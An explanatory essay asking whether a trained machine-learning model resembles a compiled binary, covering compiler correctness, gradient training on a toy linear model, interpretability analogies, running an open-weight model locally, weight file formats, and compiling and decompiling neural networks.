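# Is a trained machine learning model like a compiled binary?

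## What a compiler does and what training does

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers write the operations, such as multiplying, adding, and turning negative results into zero, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights by working through examples. A finished model usually comes as a file of weights, which is unreadable in a text editor. For the largest language models, the systems behind chatbots, the file can hold hundreds of billions of weights.

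Ordinary software is also distributed in files that look like noise. A programmer writes source code, the text of a program that people write and edit. A compiler translates that text into a binary, a file of instructions that a machine can run. Because of the likeness, people in the field often describe training as a kind of compilation and the weights as the resulting binary. Engineers have decades of practice running binaries without the programmers' help, taking them apart, rebuilding them from source to see whether the copies match, and searching them for hidden behaviour. Whether these methods would work on weights depends on what compilation and training each do with what people put into them.

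### From source code to binary

Given a C function that returns 2x+1 for a whole number x, a compiler first checks the text against the grammar of C and builds a tree from it, with addition at the root, 1 on one branch and the product of 2 and x on the other. It then translates the tree into a simpler internal language, called an intermediate representation, and does most of its optimising there. Optimising means rewriting the program to run faster or take up less space, for instance by working out constants in advance or deleting calculations whose results are never used. Finally, the compiler chooses machine instructions, assigns each value to a register (one of a small number of storage slots inside the processor) and writes out the bytes.

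Production compilers have more stages than that. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes how the Rust compiler lowers the source through two representations of its own, then hands it to LLVM, a separate program that optimises it in a further sequence of passes and generates the machine code. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy) presents CompCert, a C compiler that makes 14 passes through eight intermediate languages.

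A compiler can turn an expression as small as 2x+1 into a single instruction. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) shows the GCC compiler adding x·2+1 to a running total with one instruction, `lea`. Processor designers made `lea` for computing memory addresses, but compilers also use it for ordinary arithmetic because it can add and scale at once and put the answer in any register, as he explains in *Addressing the adding situation*. The name x doesn't appear in the instruction, which refers instead to the register the compiler chose to hold x's value.

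What compiler writers promise is that the binary does what the source means. Leroy gives this an exact form. Write S ⇓ B for "the source program S runs with observable behaviour B", where behaviour covers whether the program finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong, together with everything it reads and writes on the way. Let C be the compiled program. Then:

for every behaviour B other than going wrong, if S ⇓ B then C ⇓ B.

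"Going wrong" means attempting an operation to which the language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. The promise does not cover programs that do this. In Leroy's example, a program divides by zero but never uses the result. The compiler may delete the division, and the binary then runs without error where the source would have failed. The formula holds for programs that react only to their inputs. When a language leaves a choice open, such as the order of evaluation within an expression, the compiler may pick any option the language allows.

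With those exceptions, the guarantee covers every input. A 32-bit whole number has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and the compiled function must return 2x+1 for each one where the language defines the answer. Standard C leaves the answer undefined when 2x+1 is too large for the type, while CompCert's version of C defines it there as well. The compiler does this without trying any value of x. It rewrites the text of the rule in steps, and if each step preserves the meaning, so does the whole sequence.

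Compilers sometimes produce binaries that don't do what the source specifies. Tan and colleagues count at least 124 of these miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly have affected Rust programs. In one LLVM bug, the optimiser rewrote a negation but kept a flag, no longer valid, that marked the result as unable to overflow, so a later comparison came out false for the value −128. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports more than two dozen miscompilation bugs in the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. These faults are dangerous because the compiler gives no warning, but they are clearly faults, since anyone can compare the binary with the source and show where its behaviour differs from what the source specifies.

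### What the binary leaves out

A compiler has to preserve only a program's behaviour, so it can discard everything else. *SoK*, a survey of methods for recovering source code (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), lists the usual losses: variable names, the programmer's own data structures, the class hierarchy, and the familiar shapes of loops and branches. Comments are also lost. Optimisation then rearranges what remains, by copying one function's body into another or unrolling a loop into a straight run of instructions.

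Many different source programs therefore compile to the same binary. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), Godbolt compiles four functions that add two numbers in silly ways, including one with a loop and one that calls itself repeatedly. All four become the same single `add` instruction. The compiler rewrites each function into a standard form in the intermediate representation, where the four are identical, so it doesn't need a list of silly ways to add. In another of his examples, Clang compiles a loop that sums the whole numbers below v into a binary that has no loop and computes v(v−1)/2.

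Someone with only that binary could work out the formula but could never tell whether the programmer had written a formula or a loop. A decompiler, the tool that turns a binary back into readable code, can therefore aim for a program that behaves the same, but it can recover the original source code only by luck or a good guess.

Kohli and colleagues tested how well current tools recover source code from binaries. They compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without the symbol names that a compiler may leave in the file. They then ran eight decompiling methods built on language models on the resulting 45,000 samples. The best, Agent4Decompile, produced code that compiled and passed the original function's tests for 58% of the samples. Its code scored 0.25 for textual similarity to the original, where 1 means identical text. Another method,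 SK2Decompile, scored 0.42 for similarity but passed the tests for only 33% of the samples. Code can pass the tests and still behave differently from the original on other inputs, so 58% may slightly overstate Agent4Decompile's accuracy. In a stricter check, which recompiled the recovered code with the original compiler and settings, Agent4Decompile's output matched the original machine code byte for byte for 22% of the samples.

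### How training sets the weights

To train a model, someone chooses an architecture, which is the fixed plan of operations that uses the weights, and gathers examples of the behaviour they want. They also choose a loss, a formula that turns the model's errors on the examples into one number, which is larger when the errors are larger. The weights usually start at random values, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices so that a second run can repeat them.

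The computer then runs the model on some examples and computes the loss. For each weight, it calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats these steps, often many thousands of times. When the repetition stops, the weights are final. Running the model on a new input with the weights unchanged is called inference.

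Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, without outside libraries. The file contains the training examples, the architecture, the gradient calculation, the training loop and the inference code. One of the first lines sets the random seed to 42. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an annotated guide to the file, explains that this makes every run draw the same sequence of random choices.

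The rule 2x+1 makes about the smallest example possible. Let the architecture be wx+b, with two weights, w and b. Nobody tells the computer the rule. It gets three examples of it, written as pairs of input and answer: (0,1), (1,3) and (2,5). The loss is the mean squared error,

L = ⅓ · Σ (wx + b − y)²

where the sum runs over the three pairs. Start from w = b = 0. The model then answers 0 every time and misses by −1, −3 and −5. The gradient for w is two thirds of the sum of each miss times its x, which gives ⅔ · (0 − 3 − 10) = −8.67. For b it is two thirds of the sum of the misses, ⅔ · (−9) = −6. Both rates are negative, so raising the weights lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1 the new weights are w = 0.867 and b = 0.6, and the same calculation starts over from there.

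| Steps taken | w | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.67 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.600 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 1.324 | 0.907 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.879 | 1.162 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 1.9993 | 1.0009 | 0.0000004 |

The weights approach 2 and 1 but never reach them exactly, and the remaining error shows up away from the examples. After 100 steps, the model's answer at x = 1000 is about 2000.33, while the rule gives 2001. This is a minor problem, because more steps would make the gap as small as desired. The larger problem is that the examples did not include x = 1000 or x = 3.

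Consider the formula

2x + 1 + c·x(x−1)(x−2).

The last term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2, whatever c is, so every choice of c fits all three examples with zero loss. At x = 3 the formula gives 7+6c, which can be any number depending on c (7 if c is 0, 13 if c is 1), so the three examples alone do not define a program. The run above gave the right answer because the architecture allowed only straight lines, and exactly one straight line passes through the points.

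Suppose the architecture allows cubics instead, with four weights for the constant, x, x² and x³. All four start at zero, and training uses the same three pairs and the same loss, but with a smaller step, such as 0.01, to keep the weights from diverging. Training settles on c = −2/7, and the model gets all three examples right and gives 5.29 at x = 3. If the weight on x³ starts at 1 and the others still start at zero, the result at x = 3 is 5.71. The starting weights affect the result because the gradient responds only to errors on the examples. One combination of changes to the four weights leaves all three answers the same, so the gradient along that combination is always zero, and training never changes the part of the starting weights that lies in that direction.

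So the data, the architecture and the loss can all be the same and the programs still differ. A compiler whose output computed 2·3+1 as 5.29 would have a bug. The trained cubic's three examples can't show that it has one, because it fits all of them. A fourth example, (3,7), would force c to zero and correct this model, but if the architecture also had an x⁴ term, the four examples would leave the answer at x = 4 open. Engineers test models on examples kept out of training, which catches many errors but covers only the inputs somebody thought to include.

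### Two versions of the comparison

The best-known statement of the comparison is Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary software, he writes, people write source code and compile it into a binary that does useful work. In the newer kind, the source code is mostly the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, together with the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton with the details left blank. Training compiles the dataset into the binary, which is the final network.

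He bases this on how people work. When a network fails on some rare kind of image, its makers add labelled images of that kind and train again, rather than editing the weights directly. If source code is whatever people write and change, the dataset can reasonably be called source code. Whether it counts as source code under a software licence is a separate dispute. He expected teams to divide the work, with most people growing and cleaning the data while a few maintain the training code.

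The same essay also describes training as a search, which doesn't fit well with compiling. The programmer states a goal, such as matching a set of input and output pairs, and picks an architecture that defines a region of possible programs. The computer then searches that region for a program that works, using the dataset as a list of tests to pass. In the line-fitting example, every value of c passes, and the starting weights determine which program the search finds. A compiler translates a given text and has no comparable search to do. Karpathy's phrase about a dataset that "defines the desirable behavior" is accurate for the examples in the dataset. For other inputs, the behavior also depends on the architecture and the search.

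Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens this to reverse engineering a binary. In his analogy, the weights are the binary, and the architecture is the processor or virtual machine (a machine imitated in software) that runs it. The activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes one input, are the program's memory.

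| Ordinary software | *Software 2.0* | Olah |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Dataset and architecture | No counterpart given |
| Compiler | Training | No counterpart given |
| Binary | The trained network | The weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | No counterpart given | The architecture |
| Memory while running | No counterpart given | The activations |
| Variable | No counterpart given | A neuron, or a direction among the activations |

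People often conflate Karpathy's and Olah's versions of the analogy, which roughly agree about the binary but put the architecture in different places. Karpathy treats the architecture as part of the compiler's input, while Olah treats it as the machine that the output needs to run. The toy model shows why Olah's version matters to someone who has a file of weights. Training wx+b produces two numbers, close to 2 and 1. Someone who multiplies x by the first and adds the second gets 2x+1, but someone who swaps them gets x+2, and a file with just those numbers doesn't show which order is right.

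Olah argues for taking the likeness seriously. A network accepts so many possible inputs that nobody could understand it by trying them out. The same is true of an operating system, but engineers still come to understand operating systems by studying the code, which is a finite description of what happens on all the inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, though a long one, and Olah expects understanding them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

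His correspondence looks weakest in its last row. An engineer who takes a binary apart doesn't have the variable names but can usually tell where one variable ends and the next begins, since most bytes hold one thing. Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggests this may happen because a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. He treats solving this problem as decisive for the field's usefulness.

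The talk also fills in the entry that the written version leaves blank at the top of the table. Software developers turn a goal into source code, then compile the source code into a binary. With networks, Olah says, the training objective turns directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". That is true of normal training, although *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks whose weights language models wrote directly from a strategy. Someone decompiling a binary wants a substitute for source code that once existed, but an interpretability researcher studying any other network is looking for source code that nobody ever wrote, with no assurance that a short version exists.

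Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a trained network has a short description that people can understand, at least for hard tasks. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture, loss and learning rule of a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. People understand the code well enough to teach it in a course, but they can't say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and nobody could understand those smaller networks either.

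They say this is because most of what a working model contains comes from the world, which is full of particular facts. A balloon is rubber or foil, and the person holding it is often a child or a clown. These facts can't be derived from a general principle. A model that recognises balloons has to store something like them, and a description without them would describe a worse model.

How closely training resembles compiling depends on what counts as source. If the source is only the recipe, a trained model contains far more than its source does. No compiler produces such an output, because everything particular to a compiled program comes from text that somebody wrote, whether in the program itself or in a library. If the dataset also counts as source, as it does for Karpathy, the additional content comes from the data, but nobody has read the whole source. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning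 a new kind of programming*, points out a practical difference: however large an ordinary program is, there should be somebody who knows, or once knew, why a given line is there, but to explain one weight, an engineer would have to go back through the whole course of training.

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility that someone might yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. Since then, as Olah mentions, researchers have come to understand the curve-detecting neurons in a vision network well enough to rewrite them from scratch by hand, though these are only a small part of that one network. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay that accepts both halves of the comparison, treats results of this kind as encouraging. It describes learning as a compiler whose source is data and grants that the program never existed as text, but argues that critics have slid from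 "nobody can write this" to "nobody can understand this". The second claim needs its own evidence, and the few fragments recovered so far neither prove nor refute it.

Petricek's suggestion is to compare programs by what people can do with them, and he finds that running a network is much like running any other program, while building, understanding and verifying one are not. For somebody who has just received a file of weights, that comes down to fairly concrete questions:

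- Does the file run alone? A binary needs the right kind of processor and usually an operating system. Weights need those and an architecture as well, which reaches the machine as ordinary software, the runtime.
- Can anyone read it back? A decompiler can exploit known rules by which compilers turn code into instructions. Training follows no such rules for turning an algorithm into weights.
- Can somebody else rebuild it? The same source, compiler and settings will normally give the same bytes. Training adds a seed and a long chain of steps, each of which inherits the rounding errors of the steps before.
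- What is its source? The candidates so far are the dataset with the architecture, the short recipe, and nothing at all.
- Can anyone check it? Leroy's condition gives a compiled program a standard to meet on every input. The three pairs in the line-fitting example gave the cubic a standard at 0, 1 and 2.

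## A language model running on a laptop without a network connection

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can run on a laptop without a network connection or any help from the developer, much as a binary can. Qwen3.8-27B is a recent example. Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia* reports that Alibaba published its weights on 14 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits modification and commercial use. The model has 27 billion weights. It accepts text, images and video, and answers in text.

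### What has to be on the disk

To run it, a laptop needs:

- **The weights.** They make up almost all of the download.
- **A description of the architecture.** It gives the architecture's name and dimensions. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the model, lists 64 layers, each of which works on 5,120 numbers per token.
- **The tokenizer.** This is the table that cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each piece a number. It has 248,320 entries, some of them padding.
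- **A runtime.** A common choice is llama.cpp, a free program written mostly in C and C++.
- **Enough memory**, and a processor or graphics card that the runtime supports.

Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* package contains a 17.77 GB weight file, a second file for images and video, a script that starts llama.cpp, and a settings file for another runtime. It has no separate tokenizer or architecture file because llama.cpp's GGUF format stores both at the start of the weight file. Other packages also have a separate image file. According to bowmanslayer's *Qwen3.8-27B · GGUF (imatrix)*, llama.cpp keeps it outside the main file by design, so a user who forgets to download it has a model that accepts only text.

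The runtime is installed separately from the weights. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* gives one command that installs llama.cpp and another that downloads the weights and starts the model. Both commands need a connection the first time, but the model can then run offline.

Running the model doesn't require the training data, the training code or the optimizer state, which is the extra numbers that training keeps for each weight to decide the size of the next step. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two per weight. For 27 billion weights at four bytes per number, that comes to 216 GB, far more than the model itself. Alibaba's servers aren't needed either. Three days after the release, Cloudflare's *Qwen 3.8 27B now available on Workers AI* (2026) announced that the company was offering the model on its own platform.

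### From a typed word to the next one

Suppose the user types "The capital of France is". The tokenizer splits this into tokens, here roughly one per word, and replaces each with its number. The runtime uses each number to look up a row in a table of weights. For the last token, "is", the row is a list of 5,120 numbers, which are the first activations.

Each of the 64 layers then changes this list in two steps. The first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "is" also reflects "capital" and "France". The second expands the list to 17,408 numbers, transforms them and shrinks the result back to 5,120. After the last layer, the runtime multiplies the list by another table of weights and gets 248,320 scores, one for every entry in the tokenizer.

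The runtime turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The runtime then usually discards the unlikely tokens and draws one of the rest at random. For answers that begin with written-out reasoning, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1 and keeping only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95%. For direct answers, it recommends 0.7 and 80%. (It also limits the choice to 20 tokens in both cases.)

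If the only possible tokens are three with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The first two together pass the 95% cutoff, so the runtime drops the third and picks the second about 12% of the time. With the settings for direct answers, the first token has a probability of 94.3% and passes the 80% cutoff alone, so the runtime always picks it. The weights are the same in both cases, so a copy of the weights without the recommended settings can behave differently from the model its developers tested.

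The tokenizer turns the chosen number back into text, perhaps "Paris", and the runtime repeats the process with the longer text. For each new token it has to read almost all the weights from memory. If the weights take up 13.5 GB and the laptop's memory delivers 100 GB per second, the model can't produce more than about seven tokens per second this way, however fast the processor is.

### How much memory it takes

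The memory for the weights is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to give bytes. At 4 bits, 27 billion weights take 13.5 GB. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running the model locally, gives the total memory needed at each precision:

| Bits per weight | Weights by the formula | Total memory, according to Unsloth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.75 GB | 11–13 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17–19 GB |
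| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |

Working memory explains part of the difference, but the format names are also imprecise. ItsmeAjayKV's *Qwen3.8-27B GGUF* includes a file that averages 3.99 bits per weight and takes 13.6 GB, which is close to what the formula gives. The 17.77 GB file in the package above is also called "4-bit", but its size works out at about 5.3 bits per weight. Formats of this kind store some weights more precisely than others and add scaling factors for each block of weights.

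Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits by rounding them. Like a compiler's optimisations, it can make a program smaller or faster, but a compiler has to preserve the program's behaviour, and quantisation changes it. Unsloth measured how often its quantised versions rank the same next token first as the 16-bit original. The figure was 82.5% for a 9 GB version and between 92% and 97%, depending on the kind of text, for a 4-bit version in a format made for recent Nvidia cards. Unsloth supplies the files it measured, and a different first choice isn't always a worse one. Still, testing the 16-bit model doesn't establish how the quantised version on the laptop will behave.

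The runtime also needs memory for the conversation. In a standard attention layer, the part of a model that mixes in information from earlier tokens, every token gets a key and a value. The layer compares the current token with the earlier keys to decide how much of each earlier value to use. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the runtime stores them in a cache instead of computing them again. For each token, the cache takes

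2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

For each token, the cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every key-value head in every layer. The heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. An older Qwen3 model has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 147,456 bytes per token, or 4.8 GB for the 32,768 tokens the configuration allows. The model's roughly 4 billion weights take about 2 GB at 4 bits each, so the cache for a long conversation can take more memory than the weights.

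Only every fourth layer of Qwen3.8-27B uses standard attention, so the formula should count 16 layers rather than all 64. With 4 key-value heads of size 256, the cache takes 65,536 bytes per token, or 17.2 GB for the longest text the model accepts without changes, which is 262,144 tokens. Counting all 64 layers would wrongly give 262,144 bytes per token and 68.7 GB at full length.

The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. Based on the dimensions Qwen lists, the summary has 48 × 128 × 128 numbers per layer, or about 38 million in all. At four bytes each, they take 151 MB, however long the conversation is. So a laptop with 24 GB of memory can hold the 17.77 GB file and a 32,768-token conversation, which adds 2.1 GB to the cache, with some room left for the operating system. It can't hold a full-length conversation, even with the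 weights at exactly 4 bits.

### Closer to bytecode than to a binary

A user who tries to launch the weight file as a program gets an error because the file contains no machine instructions for the processor to run. The binary on this laptop is llama.cpp, which was compiled from source code and reads the weights as data.

Weights are therefore more like bytecode, the form in which Java programs are usually distributed. Bytecode consists of instructions for a machine that exists only in software. A runtime on the user's computer executes or translates these instructions, so the same bytecode can run on different processors, as can the same weights. Unsloth's instructions give one setting for building llama.cpp for Nvidia graphics cards and another for Apple computers, but the weight file is the same.

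But the runtime has to support the file's format. Qwen3.8 also comes in a version with 2.4 trillion weights, which Unsloth has compressed to 397 GB using new formats that store each number in little more than one bit. Only a modified llama.cpp can read that file. Even for the 27-billion-weight model, Unsloth's files for recent Nvidia cards load in vLLM, a runtime for servers, but not in SGLang, a competing runtime, which can't read the number format of one table.

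However, bytecode contains more of the program than weights do. It lists the operations in order, whereas a plain weight file has only labelled numbers. The configuration of the older Qwen3 model gives the architecture's name, `Qwen3ForCausalLM`, and its dimensions, while the runtime implements the operations in ordinary code. This fits Olah's version of the comparison, in which the architecture is the machine, better than Karpathy's. The configuration can also change what the model does. Qwen provides settings that extend the maximum length from 262,144 tokens to a million without changing the weights, but warns that they may make the model worse on shorter texts.

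Some file formats include parts of the program that plain weights lack. These formats differ in how much of the program they contain and in whether opening a file can run somebody else's code.

| Format | What the file holds | What the user still needs | Can the file bring its own code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Python objects, including weights | Python and usually the model's code | Yes |
| Safetensors | Weights with names and dimensions | Architecture, tokenizer, runtime | No |
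| GGUF | Weights, tokenizer, architecture's name and dimensions | Runtime | No |
| ONNX | Weights and the graph of operations | Runtime, and a tokenizer for text | Not normally |
| Llamafile | Weights and runtime | Operating system | Yes, it is a program |

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file is itself a small program, with instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one of these instructions can call any function that Python can reach. Someone who opens a pickle file from a stranger may therefore run the stranger's code before the model has computed anything. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used library for training, block most such calls by default. Safetensors removes the problem at its root, since the file has only a header, which lists each block of weights with its dimensions and position, and then the numbers. (A harmless file format doesn't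 make the model's answers harmless, of course.)

ONNX files are the closest to bytecode. They include a graph of every operation and the source of its inputs, so a runtime that implements the standard operations can run an architecture it wasn't written for. The weights can be in the same file or in separate ones. For a model related to the 36-layer Qwen3 model, a configuration on Hugging Face lists eight separate data files for the full-precision version and two for the 4-bit version.

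Llamafile packs llama.cpp and a model's weights into one executable that runs on several operating systems. The processor still runs llama.cpp, which reads the weights as data from the same file, so the model isn't itself a compiled binary even though it comes inside one. Windows doesn't run executables larger than 4 GB, so a Windows user would have to keep the weights of Qwen3.8-27B in a separate file. Some compilers do translate a model's operations into machine code, and their output is a compiled binary.

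### Compiling an English description

With Qwen3.8-27B, it is hard to say where the program ends and the machine begins, because the runtime supplies the operations and the weights supply nearly everything else. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using a small, fixed language model as the interpreter. This model has 0.6 billion weights and sits on the user's computer. Each program is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the interpreter do one job, and it is made from an English description such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention."

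The compiler is two models with 4 billion weights each. The first rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples of inputs and outputs. The second reads both texts and produces the adapter in a single pass, without training on the new task. The finished program is the rewritten text together with the adapter, which takes about 23 MB after compression. To run it, the interpreter attaches the adapter, reads the text followed by the user's input, and writes the answer.

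The adapter uses a method called LoRA. Where the interpreter would multiply by a table of weights W, it multiplies by W + BA instead, where A has only 64 rows and B only 64 columns. For a table of 1,024 by 1,024, this takes 131,072 extra numbers, an eighth of what a new table would need. The compiler doesn't even choose these one by one. It builds each A as a weighted sum of 64 ready-made tables,

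A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₆₄A₆₄,

and does the same for B. The interpreter has 28 layers with seven tables of weights in each, so the compiler picks 28 × 7 × 2 × 64 = 25,088 values of α for each program. They expand to about 38.5 million extra weights. The ready-made tables are the same for every program, and the compiler learned them in its own training.

This is closer to compiling than ordinary training is, since text goes in and a program comes out with no search in between. But Zhang and colleagues write the goal as Interpreter(p, x) ≈ f(x), where p is the program and f is the function the user wants. The match is only approximate, so there is no guarantee like Leroy's that the program follows the description on any given input. The compiler also accepts sloppy source text, which a C compiler would reject. When the researchers filled the descriptions with typos, grammar errors and ambiguities,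 accuracy dropped only from 66.9% to 63.3%.

To train and test the compiler, they had GPT-5.2, a large commercial model, write descriptions of text tasks with matching inputs and outputs, 10 million examples in all. The test used descriptions that the compiler had not seen, and only examples on which a second commercial model agreed with the answer. The scores count answers that match exactly:

| Method | Exact matches |
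|---|---|
| The 0.6-billion-weight model, given the description as a prompt | 9.84% |
| The same model, with all its weights fine-tuned on the training examples | 58.40% |
| The same model, with a compiled program for each description | 73.78% |
| Qwen3-32B, given the description as a prompt | 68.70% |
| gpt-oss-20B, given the description as a prompt | 85.45% |
| GPT-5.2, given the description as a prompt | 96.09% |

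The small model with compiled programs beats a model of the same family with about fifty times as many weights. The small model produces about 30 tokens per second on a MacBook with an M3 chip. Compiling also beats fine-tuning with the same examples and training budget, which is good evidence for compiling each task separately.

The result against Qwen3-32B is less secure. The compiler was trained on about a million descriptions written by the same model that wrote the test, and Qwen3-32B was not. On 1,618 descriptions that users had submitted, the compiled programs lost their lead, scoring 50.68% against 51.85% for Qwen3-32B. They also scored below a prompted model with 4 billion weights on each of four older datasets from outside the project, for example 90.64% against 93.76% on film reviews. gpt-oss-20B, which can also run offline on a good laptop, did much better on the main test. In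 the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues treated GPT-5.2's score of 96.09% as the upper limit for any program compiled with this data.

In the published system, the compiler runs on a server, so the user needs a network connection to make a program. The finished program runs offline.

*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) describes a slower compiler from the same group that restores the search. It starts with the adapter that the fast compiler produces. Two larger models then write about 2,400 examples of the task, and the compiler uses ordinary training to adjust the adapter to them in 100 steps. On a set of difficult tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, while compiling took 50.9 seconds instead of 3.5.

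That gain probably overstates the difference on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose only cases where the fast compiler had produced no exact match. They also used GPT-5.5 to write some of the examples and to judge the answers, though its judgments matched the researchers' on 97.7% of a sample of 128. As Deng and colleagues point out, the adapter may pick up errors from the models that write the examples. Those models also fill in whatever the description leaves unspecified. If the user never says whether a newsletter with a deadline is urgent, the adapter may learn an answer from the examples, and the user would have to read them to find out which.

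### What a hosted product adds

A website that offers a model runs other software around it, and that software isn't included when someone downloads the weights. The downloaded version may therefore behave differently from what people who have used the website often expect. For example, Qwen planned a hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B with built-in tools and a maximum length of a million tokens by default.

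A model can't search the web or run code on its own. It writes a request in an agreed format, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Unsloth's desktop application includes such a program, with web search and code execution. Without a connection, code execution can still work because Python is on the laptop, but web search can't.

Hosted products usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. Someone running the model offline can write their own, but can use the provider's only if the provider has published it. Many providers also run filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. The filters stay on the servers, but any refusal behavior the model learned in training is in the weights and comes with the download.

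The model also stops receiving updates, which has advantages. Zhang and colleagues complain that providers may change a hosted model without notice, so that a program built on it behaves differently. A file on a laptop changes only when somebody replaces it. For the same reason, the model's knowledge ends with its training data. A user can paste in this morning's news and ask about it, but the model will not remember it in the next conversation, because inference doesn't change the weights.

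## An image classifier compiled into machine code and recovered from it

TVM is one of the best-known programs that literally compile neural networks. The Apache TVM project, which maintains it, describes its input as "pre-trained machine learning models", so training is over before the compiler starts. For an ordinary processor, TVM can produce a standalone executable that doesn't need a separate runtime to read a weight file.

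The line-fitting model is about the smallest possible case. After 100 steps of training it had w = 1.9993 and b = 1.0009, so a compiler could translate it into one line of C, `return 1.9993*x + 1.0009;`, and a C compiler could turn that into machine code. *Compiling ML models to C for fun* (2023) does the same for small networks, where each neuron is an expression made of multiplications, additions and usually a final max(x, 0).

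The compiler must not correct the two numbers to 2 and 1. Likewise, the cubic that returned 5.29 at x = 3 must still return 5.29 after compilation. It would be a miscompilation for the binary to return 7, the value given by the rule 2x+1.

### Fusing and reordering the operations

ResNet18 is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Most of its computation is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. Further steps rescale each sum and turn negative results into zero. A compiler receives the network as a set of weights and a graph showing which operation feeds which.

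*TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) describes how the compiler first rewrites the graph. It fuses neighbouring operations, so the processor finishes all the steps for one number before starting the next, instead of writing a whole grid of numbers to memory after each operation and reading it back for the next. On an Nvidia graphics card, fused operations ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as separate ones. TVM also computes in advance whatever doesn't depend on the input, plans where each intermediate result will go in memory, and rearranges stored numbers into an order that suits the processor.

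Computing in advance can change the weights themselves. If one step computes x + 0.5 and the next doubles the result, the compiler can replace both with 2x + 1. Many image networks offer this opportunity after every convolution, where a normalisation step shifts and rescales the result by amounts that stay fixed once training ends. If the convolution gives w·x and the normalisation turns a number z into

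γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

then a single convolution with weights γw/σ and an added constant β − γμ/σ does the work of both. This probably explains why ResNet18 has 11,703,912 stored numbers in an unoptimised executable and 11,684,712 in an optimised one. Nobody can work out w from γw/σ alone, just as nobody could tell from Godbolt's binary whether the programmer had written a loop or a formula.

For each fused operation, TVM then chooses the loop order, the block size and many other details. It generates many candidate versions and uses a small machine learning model, trained on measured running times, to predict which will be fast. Like training, this is a search, but every candidate computes the same function apart from small rounding differences, so the search affects only the speed. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 3.8 times over existing frameworks that used hand-optimised libraries.

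Deep-learning compilers have bugs too. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, tried to compile two text models from PyTorch tutorials. For one of the models, all three versions of TVM they tested produced an executable whose output differed from the model's. This is a compiler bug regardless of how good the model's answers are.

Very little of the executable is machine code. Facebook's Glow compiler turned VGG16, an older image classifier, into an average of 5,729 instructions in 33 functions. VGG16's 138,357,544 weights are stored in the executable as data. The instructions implement the network's architecture, and they would be much the same if it had learned to recognise something else.

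### Getting the network back

Liu and colleagues built BTD, a decompiler for such executables. They designed it to recover the network's operations, how they connect, each operation's dimensions (such as the size of a convolution's grid) and the weights.

The researchers tested BTD on 65 executables for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. The networks were well-known image classifiers and one small text model, and the compilers were three versions each of TVM and Glow and two of Microsoft's NNFusion. BTD recovered 59 of the 65 correctly. The other six all contained ResNet18 compiled with TVM. BTD's error-checking rules could repair three of them. In the other three, the researchers had to correct one convolution by looking at the original.

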